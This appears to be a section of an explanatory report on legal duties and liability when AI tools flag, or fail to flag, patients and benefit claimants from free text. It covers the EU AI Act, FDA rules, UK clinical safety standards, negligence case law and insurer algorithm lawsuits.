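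Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. As Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

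These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and software can become high-risk in two ways:

- It is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. This covers much of the software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients.
- It has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits and services (healthcare among them), prioritising emergency calls, and triaging emergency patients.

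A system with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies, even if its developer argues that its flags are preparatory because a person looks at the record afterwards. Software that sorts a benefit office's post into "change of address" and "medical certificate" could be exempt, but software that estimates from a letter whether its writer is at risk of self-harm almost certainly could not, because it evaluates that person's health. The exemption also does not cover medical devices, which become high-risk by the other route.

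*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points to Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. That right covers Annex III uses, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 has the same limit, although Dennstädt and colleagues present it as a general duty for hospitals.

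None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A hospital patient may therefore wait eight months longer for these protections than a benefit claimant.

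### American rules on decision support

In the United States, much depends on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports health professionals' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must work with medical information about patients, must not analyse images or signals, and must offer recommendations to a professional. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

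The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It kept the condition about independent review, and it still doubts that clinicians have time for that review when a decision is urgent.

This condition is hard to apply to text, as Wisconsin's opioid alert shows. A doctor can find "heroin overdose" in the note, but that doesn't explain why a neural network gave the patient a probability of 0.68. With CONCERN, staff can see which factors raised the score, but they may not have time to consider them if the patient is deteriorating. A tool that matches word patterns and highlights the phrase behind each flag would meet the condition most easily, provided the matter wasn't urgent.

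The FDA's test relies on the clinician having a recommendation to review. If the software makes none, the clinician has nothing to review, however transparent the software is.

A separate rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers everything from paper checklists to AI. The rule applies whether or not the FDA regulates their software. Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A federal court in Mississippi has struck out the parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, but it left the duties on race, age and disability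 in place.

The duty to identify risky tools is easier to apply to scoring formulas than to programs that read free text. A kidney formula with a term for race uses race as an input, but a program that reads case notes may treat "whooped" and "spanked" differently without having race as an input. The general ban on discrimination would still cover that program, but a hospital that checked only its tools' lists of inputs would miss the problem.

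### A flag that reorders a queue

DWP's journal software only changes the order in which staff read messages, so whether a missing flag counts legally as a significant decision could depend on how quickly they get through the queue. It would be hard to call it one if staff read every message within a few hours, but much easier if an unflagged message waits from Friday night to Monday. A court would therefore need evidence of response times, which ministers haven't given to MPs.

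Being selected for a benefit review could arguably affect a claimant significantly before any member of staff decides anything. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP is testing a model that selects claims for checks on fraud and incorrect payment. DWP says its staff will always make the decisions on those cases. But the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, and it says reviews can cause unnecessary stress. DWP also keeps some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system, which makes a selection harder to challenge.

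The EU's AI Act might treat these two tools differently in a benefit office. A model that selects claims for review comes close to assessing eligibility, since a review can end a payment. A tool that looks for messages from people in distress doesn't assess eligibility, and a benefit office's inbox isn't an emergency service, so the tool may fall outside the Act's high-risk list even though its errors could lead to deaths.

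### A flag that sends an invitation

A workflow might find a diagnosis in a letter and text the patient to book an appointment without anyone approving the invitation. This is clearly automated, but an invitation that the patient can decline probably isn't significant enough to fall under Article 22 or its British replacement. It would be different if declining had a penalty, such as a lost benefit payment.

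The weak point is more likely to be the data behind the invitation. The EU and UK versions of the GDPR both require organisations to keep personal data accurate and give people the right to have errors corrected. The man in London with the false diabetes record could rely on this without proving that anyone had made an automated decision about him. UK organisations have also been required to have a procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, a date the ICO confirmed in advance in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

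In the United States, the exemption for decision support covers only recommendations to health professionals, so a tool that made recommendations directly to patients could not use it. Purely administrative software, such as a program that sends appointment reminders, has a separate exemption, but a program that reads notes, infers a disease and invites the patient to treatment does more than send reminders.

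### No flag

The hardest case is the patient or claimant whom the software did not flag. In the falls example, staff overrule the software on 95 of its 135 flags and on none of the 865 notes it leaves unflagged. If the test in SCHUFA is how strongly people draw on a score, they draw on it most strongly when it is too low to raise a flag, because nobody looks at the note.

The organisation could reply that it took nothing away from these patients. Without the software, the falls team would have had no list, and the ten missed patients would not have been phoned either. This reply is good if the service is new, but weaker if the software replaced a route that people could use before. Wisconsin's doctors can still refer any patient to the addiction team, so a patient without an alert hasn't lost anything. If the hospital accepted only referrals that came through the alert, an unflagged patient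 would have lost access to the team because of a score that no one checked.

The argument that a missing flag is a decision seems strong where a flag is the only way into a service, but weak where staff read everything anyway. Most services fall between the two, because staff are supposed to read everything but may do so late or less carefully.

Even a strong argument is of little use to people who don't know that the software missed them, as with DWP's letter scanner. The AI Act's duties to monitor a system and oversee it competently apply whether or not the person affected complains. A hospital that never checked what its software missed would find it hard to claim that it was monitoring the software properly. Duties like these are therefore likely to protect unflagged people more than individual rights do.

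### Clinicians and caseworkers

Official guidance on who answers for an error varies with its audience. The Scottish Social Services Council's guide for workers, *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), tells them, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." They must check AI recommendations before acting on them and never use AI as their only source of information.

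That is reasonable when there is a recommendation to check. A doctor who dismisses a low-oxygen alert without looking at the patient, or who follows obviously wrong advice, may well be negligent. English courts would compare the doctor's actions with what a responsible body of doctors would have done. But a worker who never received a flag had no recommendation to check. She is answerable for what she should have noticed in her ordinary work, but not for a threshold that someone else chose.

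The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026) has a similar gap. If a care provider uses AI in care planning, a member of staff must review the plan for accuracy. The passage on sensors describes how they alert staff when a resident's condition gets worse, but it mentions no check for a night when they should have done so and didn't.

### The organisation

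The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published in November 2026, is the British government's first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England. It is non-statutory and mainly for local authorities. The press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), quotes Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, as saying that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". She places responsibility higher up than the Scottish guide does.

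Trowler's emphasis seems right, because the organisation controls the conditions in which staff check a tool's output. The press release reports that an AI tool in Swindon cut the time social workers took to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half, but not how much of the remaining time they spent checking the tool's text. If the council used the time saved to give each social worker more assessments, it would be hard to justify putting all the blame on an individual who missed an error.

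Health organisations in England have a more detailed duty under DCB0160, the NHS clinical safety standard for organisations that use health IT. They must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log, and write a safety case before the system goes live. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to suppliers.

For the falls software, one hazard would be "patient at risk receives no flag". In the log, the hospital would list possible causes, such as unfamiliar wording, a note on paper or a blank answer from an LLM. It would also rate the likelihood and severity of harm and name a control, such as reading a monthly sample of unflagged notes. If the hospital had listed the hazard but never read the sample, an investigator could identify what it had failed to do. DCB0160 is a standard for health and care, so it doesn't cover DWP's letter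 scanner, although that software is also used to find people who may be suicidal.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) can take action against providers of health and social care in England. In *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, CQC says that AI can support human decisions but not replace them. It expects providers to monitor AI outputs continuously and to have clear ways to deal with any harm. It relies on existing regulations, mainly Regulation 12 on safe care and Regulation 17 on good governance. CQC doesn't approve individual tools, so a provider can't cite CQC approval in its defence. CQC also admits that accountability can be unclear when things go wrong, and that human oversight can increase staff workload.

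An injured patient seeking compensation would usually sue the organisation. Hospitals owe their patients a duty of care that extends beyond what doctors do. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the trust had been negligent. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that puts a patient in the wrong place in the queue, but the claimant would still have to show that the hospital had fallen below a reasonable standard. A single missed flag wouldn't prove that, because even well-run software misses some people.

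A benefit claimant would probably have a harder time. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a public authority doesn't owe someone a duty of care merely because it has powers that could protect them. It may owe one if it has taken on responsibility for that person's safety. The claimant could argue that DWP did so when it began to scan messages for signs of suicide. DWP could answer that scanning two million messages a month doesn't amount to taking on responsibility for each sender's safety.

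### The supplier

An injured person usually knows much less than the supplier about how the software works. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved* describes this problem in a national project to watch over older and disabled people at home. If the system missed a crisis, the fault could lie with the developer, the operator, the care workers, the institutions that train them or the local government. The project's published request for proposals doesn't divide liability among them. Song Moon-sun, a welfare researcher, told the newspaper that the people affected would find it almost impossible to prove a defect in a complex algorithm, and that manufacturers might withhold their records as trade secrets.

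The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses part of this by treating software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by defective software won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers commercial products, so it would be little help against a public body that wrote its own software. The UK still has its 1987 law, and it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product under that law.

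Many suppliers also depend on another company's LLM. Punzi and colleagues explain that, under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system this way is responsible for the system's compliance. It may lack the technical information to demonstrate compliance, which makes oversight harder for the organisation that buys the system.

Buyers can settle some of these questions in the contract. Korea JoongAng Daily cites British telecare guidelines from October 2026, which recommend setting out from the bidding stage each party's role in handling failures. For a flagging tool, the contract could say who tests for missed cases, who pays for the testing, and how soon the supplier must report changes to the model. It could also guarantee the buyer access to the logs.

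### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided a case about a flag that software raised, or failed to raise, after reading free text. Two English rulings from 2026 relate fairly closely to the question of human review. *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a case about whether three children should go into care. An independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot to generate an entire report from her notes. She said the conclusions were her own, but two of her reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including one that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The judge gave her evidence little weight, partly because of the AI use and partly because the evidence lacked rigour.

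The social worker had accepted full professional responsibility for her first report, but this didn't persuade the court that she had properly overseen the later ones. An organisation that tells a court "a member of staff signed this off" might face similar doubts. In the other case, *Abbott v MOD*, the court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could examine how the tool had reached its results. Both rulings concern evidence, and neither decides who must compensate someone for a software error.

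The nearest comparison on liability comes from American lawsuits against health insurers. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families say that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment early for older patients' care after they left hospital. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that doctors make the decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide.

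The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients appealed. If 10,000 patients received refusals, 20 would appeal and at least 18 would win. Those 20 would probably have unusually strong cases, so their success wouldn't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. Finding out would require reviewing a random sample, as with unflagged notes.

The suit against Cigna, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, is more directly about review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna says the system is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. The plaintiffs had argued that their plans required a medical director, not an algorithm, to decide what was medically necessary.

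Neither ruling decided whether the insurer had broken its promises, but both cases suggest that a written promise of human review can create liability if the review is a formality. Hospitals and councils should bear this in mind when they assure the public that staff check everything. The comparison is limited in two ways. Neither tool, as the plaintiffs describe it, works mainly by interpreting free text. Also, a patient receives an insurer's refusal and can appeal it, but someone who is not flagged receives no decision to appeal.

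### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

Suppose that the woman who wrote to DWP from her sister's house came to harm, and an investigator wanted to know why nobody had contacted her. Her letter scored 0.69 in that invented example, too low for the daily list once DWP had raised the threshold to 0.75. These records would let the investigator trace what happened:

| Record | What the investigator could establish |
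|---|---|
| The original letter, and the text that reached the model | Whether transcription or redaction removed the signs of abuse |
| A processing status, such as "scored", "unreadable" or "no answer" | Whether the software judged the letter or never read it |
| The score, threshold, label wording and software version on that day | Why 0.69 was not enough |
| Who raised the threshold, when, and on what evidence | Whether managers knew that more people would be missed |
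| Who opened the letter, when, and what the screen showed them | Whether anyone had a real chance to notice, or saw only "change of address" |
| What that person did, and any reason they gave | Whether they considered the risk |
| Results of sampling unflagged letters, and earlier complaints | Whether DWP knew, or should have known, about similar misses |

Ordinary system logs would supply the scores and times. The records of the threshold and the sampling often matter most for responsibility, because they show what managers knew, but someone has to create them deliberately.

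Organisations also have to keep these records long enough to answer a later claim. Under the AI Act, deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. In England, an adult usually has three years to bring a personal injury claim, and a child's three years start at 18. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the Act and still be unable to explain a missed flag when a claim arrived. As with DWP's letters, a hospital could keep the scores and settings for years without keeping another copy of the text.

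A supplier may refuse to hand over its part of the record. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. It held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. That right applies only to automated decisions, so an unflagged person would first have to establish that a missing flag counts as one.
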